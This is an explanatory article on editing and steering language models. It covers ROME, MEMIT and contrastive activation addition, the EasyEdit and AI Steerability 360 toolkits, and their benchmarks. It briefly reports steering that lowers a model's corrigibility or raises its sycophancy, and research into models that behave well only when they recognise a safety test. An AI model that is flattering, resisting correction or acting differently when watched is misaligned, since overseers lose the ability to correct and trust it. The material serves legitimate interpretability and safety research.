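# Open-source toolkits for editing and steering language models: research use, deployment control and misuse

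## What are model editing and model steering?

Model editing and model steering are two ways to change how a language model behaves after its developer has finished training it. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, which lets it write replies, summaries or code. Editing makes a small, targeted change, usually to the numbers stored in the model's files. For example, an edited model might give a new answer about one building but its old answers about all others. Steering leaves the files unchanged and alters the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a text, for example to make its replies more polite. Much of the early work on both aimed to find out how language models work internally. Free software libraries now let anyone who can download a model edit or steer it.

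### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. GPT-2 XL, a small model used in several experiments below, has 1.5 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 2 models have between 7 and 70 billion. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has the files containing them has a copy of the model.

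Activations are numbers that exist only while the model runs. Almost all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a running sum. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. Every layer then adds to that list twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Below, h stands for this list at one layer and one token. In a real model, h has thousands of entries, and their values change with the text.

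Developers usually train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text gives the model most of its command of language and facts. Post-training then shapes its replies, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. "Safeguards" here means the resulting tendency to refuse, which is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned. A company that runs its own model can also add protections outside the weights. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends doing so, with separate protections at training, at deployment and in later monitoring.

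Those outer layers are not included when a model's weights become public. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. With a closed model, users send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Editing needs access to the weights, and steering needs access to the activations. The developer of a closed model has both and its customers ordinarily have neither, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them.

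### The ordinary alternatives

Most people who want a model to behave differently write a prompt. A company might put "answer politely and briefly" before every customer's question. This requires no training, and anyone can undo it by deleting the sentence, but the control is indirect. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt models, notes that results shift with the wording of a prompt and the order of its examples, and that instructions take up part of the limited text a model can process at once.

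Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples. It suits broad, lasting changes, but it needs data and computing power and can damage abilities unrelated to the examples, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Some variants need less computing power. The best known, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones.

Editing and steering aim to change a model's behaviour more narrowly than retraining does, and with fewer resources. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an open-source editing toolkit, defines the goal of editing as changing behaviour efficiently with minimal effect on the model's responses to unrelated inputs.

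| Method | What changes | Does it last? | How to switch it off | Can the user grade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Only while the text is in the input | Delete the text | Loosely, by rewording |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, or a small added set | Yes | Go back to a saved copy, or detach the added set | Loosely, by training more or less |
| Editing | A few of the weights | Yes | Go back to a saved copy | Not in normal use |
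| Steering | Activations | Only while the software keeps adding the vector | Stop adding it | Yes, with one number |

### Steering: adding a vector

The basic operation is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector (a list of numbers as long as h), α is the steering strength, and h′ is the resulting activation, which the model passes to its next layer. In describing the steering toolkit EasySteer, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) explain that a positive α strengthens the trait that v represents and a negative α weakens it. When α is zero, steering has no effect.

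The usual way to compute the vector v is to collect texts that show a trait and texts that show its opposite, run the model on all of them, and record the activations at one layer. The vector is the average activation over the first set minus the average over the second.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers. Two polite texts produce (4, 1) and (2, 3), with the average (3, 2). Two rude texts produce (1, 2) and (1, 0), with the average (1, 1). The politeness vector is then

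v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1).

When the model processes a new request, the activation at that layer is h = (2, 2). With α = 1 it becomes (4, 3), which is further in the direction that separates the polite texts from the rude ones. With α = 0.5 it becomes (3, 2.5), a smaller shift in the same direction. With α = −1 it becomes (0, 1), and the reply should be ruder. The weights are the same in all cases.

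Early work by Turner and colleagues in 2023 took the difference between just two opposing prompts, which gave noisy vectors. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs, and their method became a standard one. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one for the behaviour of interest and one for its opposite. In their notation

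v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)],

where D is the set of pairs and |D| their number, p is a question, c₊ and c₋ are the two answers, and a(p, c) is the activation at the chosen layer on the answer letter. Since the two texts differ by a single token, most of what they have in common cancels out. During use, the software adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

The effect is easiest to see on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When asked about a plan to eat only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with α = 2 and talked about sugar, fat and a balanced diet with α = −2. The measured results were more mixed. On 50 test questions about corrigibility (whether a model accepts being changed), the larger Llama 2 13B gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. On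 sycophancy, the same settings gave 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector slightly lowered a score it should have raised. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) also describes effects that vary a good deal between behaviours.

Steering can also add to the effect of prompting. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for corrigible answers raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector, compared with ten minutes on two processors to fine-tune the 7B model on 1,000 examples. Making the vector therefore took at least three quarters less processor time, though neither method takes much on a model of this size.

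The formula doesn't set the value of α, so in practice people find it by trial. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) built a vector from supportive and dismissive messages and tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 4.0 on 100 text-message dialogues set aside for tuning. Too large a value spoils the text. In the two-number example, α = 10 would turn (2, 2) into (22, 12), far from anything the polite or rude texts produced. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of α on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As α grew, the model's leaning towards the target trait rose roughly linearly, then levelled off. Its ability to produce coherent, on-topic text was highest when α was near zero and fell as α moved away in either direction. The paper suggests that training concentrates activations in a limited region and that the later layers handle anything outside it badly.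 This is an assumption, although curves derived from it fit the measurements closely.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied how steering vectors develop during training, using published training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B. They instructed each snapshot to write 100 passages portraying a trait and others portraying its opposite, used a second model to discard the failures, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. For traits such as impoliteness and sycophancy, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early snapshots pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones but still steered the finished chat model. The impoliteness vector had less effect after the model was trained to imitate well-mannered answers, but it still worked, so post-training had weakened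 the trait without removing the direction that controls it.

### Editing: rewriting one entry in a store

A steering vector affects a trait across every text. Changing a single fact requires a more selective method. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and presented evidence about where a model stores its facts.

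To find the location, they gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and recorded all activations. They then repeated the run with random noise added to the numbers for the subject's name, which usually made the answer wrong. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one activation at a time to its clean value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect there.

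This fits a reading of the feed-forward block as a store of keys and values, an idea Ferrando and colleagues trace to work by Geva and colleagues in 2021. The first half of the block turns the incoming activation into a list of numbers, the key k. The second half multiplies k by a weight matrix W to get the value v = Wk, which the block adds to the running sum. (Here v no longer means a steering vector.) A key might stand for the Space Needle, and its value might carry the information that leads the model to say "Seattle".

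ROME replaces W by a new matrix Ŵ under two conditions. The chosen key must give the new value exactly, so Ŵk = v. And the keys already in the store must keep their old values as nearly as possible. If the columns of a matrix K are the old keys and the columns of V are their values, the second condition means making the total squared difference between ŴK and V as small as the first condition allows. The solution is

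Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C is the key covariance, KKᵀ, a table of how strongly the entries of the old keys vary together. No list of the old keys exists, so the method estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the gap between the desired value and the one the store currently returns, v − Wk, scaled so that the edit closes it exactly. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which keys the edit affects, and the factor C⁻¹ gives less weight to the directions that ordinary keys use most. The method gets its name from the fact that a column multiplied by a row makes a matrix of rank one.

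The derivation assumes that training made W the best fit to the old pairs, so WC = VKᵀ. Adding the condition Ŵk = v to the same fitting problem gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the formula for Ŵ. Substituting that formula into Ŵk = v determines Λ.

You can do the whole edit by hand if each key has only two numbers. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that W maps every key to itself. The key (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle and (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower, while the value (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. The edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, so k = (1, 0) and the new value is v = (0, 1).

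- The current value is Wk = (1, 0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1, 1).
- C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and its product with k is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1).
- The column Λ times the row (1, 0) is a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- Added to W, it gives Ŵ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), so the fact about the Eiffel Tower is unchanged. But the edit also affects (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited key. It used to return (1, 1) and now returns (0, 2). In a real model, keys for related subjects do overlap, and this is one way an edit can change facts that nobody meant to change.

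In practice, Meng and colleagues computed k by averaging over 50 short random openings, each followed by the subject's name, so that the edit would not depend on one context. They found v by searching numerically for a list of numbers that makes the model produce "Paris" when substituted for the block's output. They also kept changes to the model's description of what kind of thing the Space Needle is as small as possible.

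They then tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements, one edit at a time. The new answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer stayed more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning of one layer on the same statements did as well on the edited sentence, but the true answer stayed more probable for neighbouring subjects in only 40.4% of cases. The method writes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs a second edit to name it when asked about the landmarks of Paris.

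*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, the successor to ROME. MEMIT solves a similar fitting problem for a batch of new keys and values together and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers (six in the model GPT-J). After 10,000 edits, GPT-J reproduced 96.7% of the new facts, compared with 21.0% when the researchers applied ROME once for each fact. Researchers still use MEMIT as a reference method, for instance in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026).

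### Where the two meet

The line between editing and steering is less sharp than the table above makes it look. Xu and colleagues write both as changes to a single step of the computation, in which a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb).

Here h is the layer's input, ΔW and Δb are the changes, and m₁ and m₂ set their size. A ROME edit is a ΔW. A steering vector is a Δb, with m₂ corresponding to α. The contribution of ΔW depends on the input, so a well-made edit does almost nothing unless the text produces the right key. The contribution of Δb is the same for every input. Editing therefore suits single facts, while simple steering suits general traits such as tone.

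Permanence is a weaker distinction between editing and steering. A steering effect can be made to last by writing the vector into the model's files as a bias, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes how to turn steering vectors into edits of particular components. Conversely, *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) changes facts by steering alone. Its method intervenes in the middle and later layers when a text falls within the scope of the edit, and otherwise runs the original model. Prompting is related to these methods too, since *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that suitable changes to vectors and matrices can reproduce a prompt's effect in a standard transformer.

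Edited and steered models differ in what people have to pass on. An edited model is an ordinary set of weights that runs in any program able to run the original, and its format doesn't show that it was changed. Unless someone has written the steering vector into the weights, sharing a steered model requires the original model files, the vector, which is a short list of numbers, and software that can add it at the right layer while the model runs.

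## What does a shared toolkit standardise?

ROME, MEMIT and the contrastive steering method each began as code that one research group wrote for its own paper. In early 2023, anyone who wanted to compare two editing methods had to get two unrelated programs running, convert the same facts into two formats and decide what would count as success. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, pointed out that the field lacked a comprehensive comparison under uniform conditions. Several of these researchers, at Zhejiang University, then built EasyEdit (2023), a library that offers many editing methods through one interface and tests them all in the same way. EasyEdit2 (2025), from the same university, and IBM's AI Steerability 360 (2026) do something similar for steering.

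A shared toolkit can standardise the code that carries out a method and the settings that the method leaves open, such as which layer to change. It can also standardise the tests, meaning the questions and scoring rules used to judge whether the change worked. Two groups can run identical code and still disagree because their settings or tests differ.

| Toolkit | Code | Settings | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
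| EasyEdit | Many editing methods behind one call | Default values for each method and model | The same measures for every method |
| EasyEdit2 | Separate parts for making and applying steering vectors | One file for the experiment, others for each method | A choice of scoring tools, which users can extend |
| AI Steerability 360 | Prompts, weights, activations and output in one pipeline | Users can vary any setting over a range | Reusable tasks, each with its own scores |

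### One interface for many methods

EasyEdit has four main parts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants an old model to name Joe Biden as US president. The user gives the Editor the question, the new answer and a rewording of the question for testing. The Editor converts them into the format the model needs, since some architectures take the question and answer separately and others take them joined together. A few methods need a helper network, which the Trainer prepares before the edit. The Method then makes the change. Evaluate tests the model before and after the edit, and the user receives the scores and the edited model.

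Every method has its own version of a function called apply_to_model, but all versions take the same kind of request and return edited weights. A user can replace ROME with another method by changing only the method's name and settings file in the script. Outside researchers can add a method by writing a function with the prescribed inputs. According to EasyEdit's documentation, the function must also return a copy of the weights it replaced. The library can then undo each edit before testing the next, or let the edits accumulate if the user prefers.

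The coverage is uneven, though. The documentation lists eight model families. ROME works with seven of them, the SERAC method with three and the MELO method with one. Three methods that Yao and colleagues had compared (T-Patcher, KE and CaliNet) are missing because of compatibility problems.

*EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides steering into two jobs. A vector generator runs the model on contrasting texts and saves the resulting vector. A vector applier loads one or more saved vectors and adds them while the model runs, together with a prompt if the user wants one. Because each vector is a separate file, people can reuse it without generating it again. The toolkit includes a library of ready-made vectors for purposes such as sentiment and safety. The example on the project page ends with a reset command that removes the steering.

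Users can also merge vectors. For example, linearly merging the earlier politeness vector (2, 1) with an invented brevity vector (−1, 3) at equal weights gives (0.5, 2), so most of the first entry cancels out. A method called TIES instead picks one sign for each entry, here plus for both, and averages only the values with that sign, which gives (2, 2). TIES also discards small entries beforehand, a step this example omits. DARE-TIES discards entries at random and scales up the rest. Xu and colleagues' benchmark covers only single methods, so it doesn't show how well merging preserves the separate effects.

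*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" more broadly, for any lightweight, deliberate control of a model. The toolkit sorts methods by where they intervene. In the table below, x is the prompt, θ stands for the weights, and p(x; θ) gives the probabilities of the model's possible outputs.

| Place | What the method changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
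| Input | The prompt | p(σ(x); θ) | Adding worked examples |
| Structure | The weights or architecture | p(x; θ′) | Fine-tuning |
| State | Activations or attention during a run | p(x; θ, h) | Steering vectors |
| Output | How the software picks the next tokens | d(p)(x) | Searching for highly rated replies |

Here σ is a function that rewrites the prompt, θ′ is the new set of weights, h is the code that alters the values the model computes internally, and d is the altered procedure for choosing tokens. A "steering pipeline" contains one or more methods that act at any of these four points. The user calls one function to do any necessary training and another to generate text. The second function works as it would with an ordinary model.

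Pipelines make it easier to test how methods work together, which is hard to predict. Miehling and colleagues tested one pipeline on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. They combined PASTA, a state method that directs a model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt, with DeAL, an output method that searches among possible continuations. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, the combination could give a better balance between truthful and informative answers than either method alone. They hypothesise that PASTA gives the search better candidates.

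The toolkit also breaks activation steering itself into four parts:

- The estimator computes something from data, usually a steering vector.
- The selector picks the layer or other site to change.
- The transform determines how the change is made, for instance by addition.
- The gate decides at each step whether to apply the change at all.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), by Panickssery and colleagues, and an earlier method by Turner and colleagues both add a vector and keep the gate always open. CAA's estimator uses many pairs of texts. The earlier method uses just one pair, and it adds the vector only when the model first reads the prompt. Inference-time intervention, whose gate is also always open, trains a small classifier on each attention head (one of several units inside an attention block) and steers the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. Dividing methods into these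 four parts is useful for experiments, because a researcher can replace one part, keep the other three, and attribute any change in the results to the replacement.

### Settings are harder to share

ROME's formula for rewriting a weight matrix doesn't specify which matrix to rewrite, so EasyEdit supplies default layers. For Llama 2 7B, ROME edits layer 5, MEMIT spreads its changes over layers 4 to 8, and GRACE, another editing method, works at layer 27. Wang and colleagues chose the ROME and MEMIT layers by tracing where the model recalls facts, and the GRACE layer based on high success rates in pilot runs. New users can start from these defaults without repeating the search.

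Even full settings files don't guarantee identical results. The EasyEdit team warns that scores vary slightly with the graphics processor and the version of Transformers, the library that runs the models. To reproduce its ROME results on one benchmark, users must also switch off half precision, a format that saves memory by storing each number less exactly.

Steering strength, α, also has no common scale. AI Steerability 360 can rescale a vector to length one before adding it. For the politeness vector (2, 1), whose length is about 2.24, this gives roughly (0.89, 0.45). With α = 1, the original vector moves the activation (2, 2) to (4, 3), while the rescaled one moves it only to (2.89, 2.45). Miehling and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama 2 7B with a strength of −10 at layer 15, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used strengths between −2 and 2. These strengths are hard to compare unless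 both groups also report how they scaled their vectors.

EasyEdit2 records settings in one file for the whole experiment and further files for each method, and Xu and colleagues published the files behind their results. They recommend middle to late layers and warn that a higher strength doesn't consistently help and can make behaviour unstable. So the toolkit standardises how people write settings down, but users still have to find good values for each model and purpose.

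AI Steerability 360 automates part of that search by running the same test over a range of values. Miehling and colleagues demonstrated this with PASTA on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They gave the model requests with instructions that a program can check, such as writing an email of at least 500 words without commas. They tried six strengths from 5 to 30 and generated ten replies to each request. They then counted the instructions the model followed and used a separate model to rate the quality of its replies.

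Instruction following was best at a PASTA strength of about 10 to 15, although reply quality had already fallen by then. Both scores got worse at higher strengths. PASTA's strength rescales attention and is different from the α in the steering formula, but setting either too high does damage. A paper that reported results only at strength 10, or only at strength 30, would give a misleading picture of the method.

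The researchers acknowledge that it is still difficult to define and find the best settings. Their toolkit also depends on Transformers, which runs models much more slowly than a serving engine such as vLLM. This limits how large a test people can practically run for each value.

### Four measures of an edit

EasyEdit's tests may be the most influential thing it standardised for editing. Yao and colleagues adopted three measures from earlier work (reliability, generalisation and locality) and added a fourth, portability. Each measure tests the edited model with a different kind of question, for example after an edit that changes the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden.

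| Measure | Example question | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the president of the US? | Joe Biden |
| Generalisation | Who is the leader of the United States? | Joe Biden |
| Locality | Who is the president of France? | The same as before the edit |
| Portability | Which party does the US president belong to? | The Democratic Party |

The portability question comes from *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field. To answer it, the model has to combine the new fact with something it learned before the edit.

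Let f(q) be the original model's most probable answer to a question q, and let f′(q) be the edited model's. The edit should make the model answer question x with y. Each bracket below equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

- Reliability is the average of [f′(x) = y] over all edits.
- Generalisation is the average of [f′(q) = y] over rewordings q of x.
- Locality is the average of [f′(q) = f(q)] over questions q that the edit should not affect.
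- Portability is the average of [f′(q) = z] over related questions q, where z is the answer that follows from y.

An unchanged answer counts as a success for locality even if it was wrong before the edit. To test portability, Yao and colleagues replaced the subject's name with an alias, reversed the relation (if A is married to B, then B is married to A) or asked a question that needed one further step of reasoning, like the one about the party. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME succeeded in 37.4% of cases with an alias, 46.4% with a reversed relation and 50.9% with a further step.

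These definitions are stricter than some earlier ones. Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Suppose a model edited to answer Biden instead of Trump gives Biden a probability of 20%, Trump 10% and Barack Obama 40%. The edit passes that test but fails EasyEdit's, because the most probable answer is still wrong. Success scores from the two tests therefore aren't comparable.

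EasyEdit adds its own scoring rule for locality, which it measures token by token. If only the last token of a three-token answer changes, the edit scores 66.67%. This overstates locality if the last token was the one that mattered. Beyond the four main measures, Wang and colleagues included fluency, which drops when a model repeats itself, and efficiency, which is the time and memory an edit takes.

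### What the comparison revealed

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used EasyEdit to run eight methods on Llama 2 7B with ZsRE, a collection of factual questions.

| Method | How it works | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | Fine-tunes one layer | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 |
| SERAC | Sends relevant questions to a second, smaller model | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 57.82 |
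| IKE | Puts the new fact and examples in the prompt | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |
| MEND | Trains a helper network to compute weight changes | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 |
| KN | Changes individual units linked to the fact | 28.95 | 28.43 | 65.43 | 37.18 |
| ROME | Rewrites one weight matrix | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| MEMIT | Rewrites matrices in several layers | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 |
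| GRACE | Swaps in a stored activation for similar inputs | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 |

GRACE is the clearest case for using several measures. Judged only on reliability and locality, it looks almost perfect, but its edits practically never worked when the question was reworded. Wang and colleagues suggest that activations in this type of model may not express meaning explicitly enough for GRACE to match two wordings of the same question. Fine-tuning can fail in the opposite way. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, reliability reached 99.90% and generalisation 97.53%, but the model kept its old answers to only 1.02% of unrelated questions.

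Running the same code on different models also showed that testing a method on only one model can mislead. ROME had a reliability of 99.34% on ZsRE with GPT-NeoX-20B but only 22.23% with OPT-13B. Yao and colleagues traced the low score to the matrix C in ROME's formula, which the method has to invert but which has no inverse in OPT-13B.

The methods also differ in how much time and memory they need. For ten edits to a Llama model with 7 billion weights, ROME took 188 seconds and 31 gigabytes of graphics memory. MEND took 6 seconds and 46 gigabytes, but it needs training beforehand, and Wang and colleagues report the training time separately.

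The portability scores are somewhat suspect. GRACE scores 56.87% on questions that depend on the new fact, but it hardly ever gives that fact when the original question is reworded, so the edit seems unlikely to account for most of the score. Six of the other seven methods also score between 51% and 68%, and the table has no row for the unedited model, which might answer some of these questions correctly anyway. EasyEdit computes that baseline, so later users can check. The paper also describes SERAC as completely failing to pass on the edited knowledge, but its table gives SERAC 57.82%, slightly more than ROME. According to the acknowledgements, a user reported a problem with the portability measure on this model, which may explain the mismatch.

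The table covers single edits to a 2023 model and is now mostly of historical interest. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) applied the same four measures to ten methods and found reliability close to zero for ROME and MEMIT when edits accumulated. By contrast, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* describes classic methods that generalised unexpectedly well on the latest models in ordinary chat use.

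### Shared mistakes and harder questions

A mistake in shared code affects everyone who uses it. In November 2024, the EasyEdit team fixed bugs in its versions of ROME and MEMIT and updated the results in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a comparison that had used EasyEdit for all its experiments. The team reported better results after the fixes, so researchers who ran the earlier versions may have underrated the methods. With a common library, though, one fix reaches everyone who installs the update.

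The comparison with fine-tuning changed even more. FT-L, the version of fine-tuning in the 2023 table, uses the prediction at a single position to raise the probability of all the answer's tokens at once, whereas ordinary training predicts them one after another. On a user's advice, the team added a corrected version, FT-M, in March 2024. On ZsRE, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 53.93% of edits succeeded with FT-L, 99.98% with FT-M and 96.77% with ROME. FT-M also beat ROME on locality and portability. Wang and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that editing surpasses traditional fine-tuning in reliability and generalisation, but they had compared it with FT-L.

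ROME's locality score also fell, from 99.63% in the 2023 table to 53.67% in the later study. The model was slightly different and the code had changed, but the later study also used a new set of questions. The original questions came from a general question-answering collection and were often unrelated to the edited subject. The new ones test closer facts, such as other properties of the same subject. In the president example, a new question would ask for the capital of the United States instead of the president of France.

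The drop fits the way ROME works, because questions about the same subject can produce similar keys and trigger the edit. MEND fell much less, from 97.04% to 92.79%, which put it ahead of ROME. A fair comparison therefore requires the same questions as well as a shared definition of locality. If those questions are too easy, everyone who uses them can miss side effects.

### Tests for steering

Steering has no equally settled set of measures. EasyEdit2 lets users score outputs with fixed rules, a trained classifier or another language model, which can also score new traits that users define. This flexibility suits the wide range of traits people want to steer, but two papers can both use EasyEdit2 and have no test in common.

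In their own benchmark, Xu and colleagues tested four methods on two models: CAA; STA, which refines the CAA vector by splitting activations into simpler features; LM-Steer, which transforms the numbers the model uses to choose words; and an automatically written prompt. One task used Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, to measure how often a model avoided toxic text when continuing 1,200 prompts. The other measured how often its continuation of a neutral text was positive.

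| Method | Gemma-2-9B, non-toxic | Gemma-2-9B, positive | Qwen2.5-7B, non-toxic | Qwen2.5-7B, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.29% | 59.38% | 58.38% | 55.54% |
| CAA | 64.72% | 72.76% | 66.88% | 66.32% |
| STA | 63.55% | 72.78% | – | – |
| LM-Steer | 63.80% | 60.38% | 73.47% | 59.38% |
| Automatic prompt | 58.96% | 66.96% | 60.13% | 62.16% |

Every method did at least slightly better than no steering, but with about 1,200 outputs per score, two toxicity results can differ by up to roughly four percentage points by chance. CAA's gain on Gemma, from 58.29% to 64.72%, is larger than that, but the prompt's gain of 0.67 points and the gaps between CAA, STA and LM-Steer on the same task are not. Over a third of Gemma's outputs were still toxic with the best method. The task doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, even though the paper labels the score "defense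 rate".

The ranking again depends on the model. LM-Steer was clearly the best at avoiding toxic text on Qwen but had no advantage on Gemma. It also made the writing more repetitive. In the sentiment task on Qwen, its fluency score fell from 5.03 to 3.32, while CAA's stayed at 5.05.

Xu and colleagues advertise that users can steer a model with a single example. The example on their project page is a question about the model's feelings, with a joyful answer and a neutral one. But they drew 2,000 training examples for each task in the benchmark, so the scores don't measure how well a vector from one example works.

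AI Steerability 360 standardises the testing procedure and leaves the choice of test open. A "use case" specifies the task, its data and its scores, and a "benchmark" runs any number of pipelines on it. In its documentation, IBM presents this as a remedy for researchers developing and evaluating steering methods in isolated settings. The design makes it easy to score side effects too, as the PASTA experiment did with the quality of replies. Miehling and colleagues concede that the design can't catch changes that nobody thought to measure.

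### Who uses the toolkits?

EasyEdit has the best evidence of outside use. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 1,610 stars and 196 forks on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2024. Stars are bookmarks and forks are copies, so neither figure measures how many people ran the software. Work by other groups is better evidence. Thomas Hartvigsen, the lead author of GRACE, helped add his method, and researchers at East China Normal University supported the addition of MELO. CLMEEval, a benchmark for editing models that write computer code, is built on EasyEdit. In March 2025, an outside contributor helped add a new way of testing edits, taken from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, a paper that questioned the existing tests.

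The four measures are also used outside the software. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024), for instance, uses them under the same names, except that it calls generalisation "generality". Shared measures make papers easier to read side by side, although the locality results show how far scores with the same name can diverge.

Most of the public activity around AI Steerability 360 comes from IBM. IBM Research's *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path* announced the toolkit in October 2025, and Miehling and Wei presented it at the NeurIPS conference that December in *Learning to Steer LLMs with AI Steerability 360 and In-Context Explainability 360*. The toolkit paper followed at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. This activity is evidence of promotion, but not of adoption by other groups. All three toolkits have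 permissive licences, so outsiders are free to build on them.

The number of toolkits has grown. Miehling and colleagues list ten tools for working with a model's activations, including EasyEdit2 and EasySteer. EasyEdit2 and AI Steerability 360 each have their own version of CAA, with different settings files and tests. Xu and colleagues evaluated the EasyEdit2 version on toxicity and sentiment with Gemma and Qwen, while Miehling and colleagues demonstrated the AI Steerability 360 version on sycophancy with Llama 2. Neither paper compares the two versions' results on the same model.

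## How do safety researchers use these toolkits?

EasyEdit2 and AI Steerability 360 supply ready-made steering methods, but safety researchers often need a more basic tool that lets them read and change a model's activations at any point they choose. General-purpose libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight do this. Researchers use them to build lie detectors, to find where a model computes something, and to test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test. This last use requires software that can handle very large models and a steering vector that changes what the researcher intends and little else.

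### Reading and changing activations

The basic device is a hook, a short function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point, such as the output of layer 15. It can copy the activation or replace it. Researchers can use the same vector to measure activations and to steer the model. For example, the earlier politeness vector, rescaled to length one, is (0.89, 0.45). Multiplying its entries by those of an activation and adding the results gives a score of 2.68 for (2, 2) and 0.45 for (0, 1), so the first activation lies further in the polite direction. Adding the vector to the activation steers the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed both uses for persona vectors, which represent character traits. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, for example to separate lies from honest statements.

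The libraries differ mainly in what they attach their hooks to. TransformerLens, which dates from 2022, originally rebuilt every model inside one common program. Researchers could write an experiment once and run it on any supported model. However, someone had to reprogram each new architecture by hand, and any departure from the original could introduce errors. By default, the library also adjusted the weights to simplify analysis. GPT-2, for example, subtracts the average of an activation's entries before each block uses it, so TransformerLens removed that average in advance. An activation of (4, 2) became (1, −1). The predictions stay the same apart from rounding, but lengths and angles measured inside the adjusted model can differ from those in the original.

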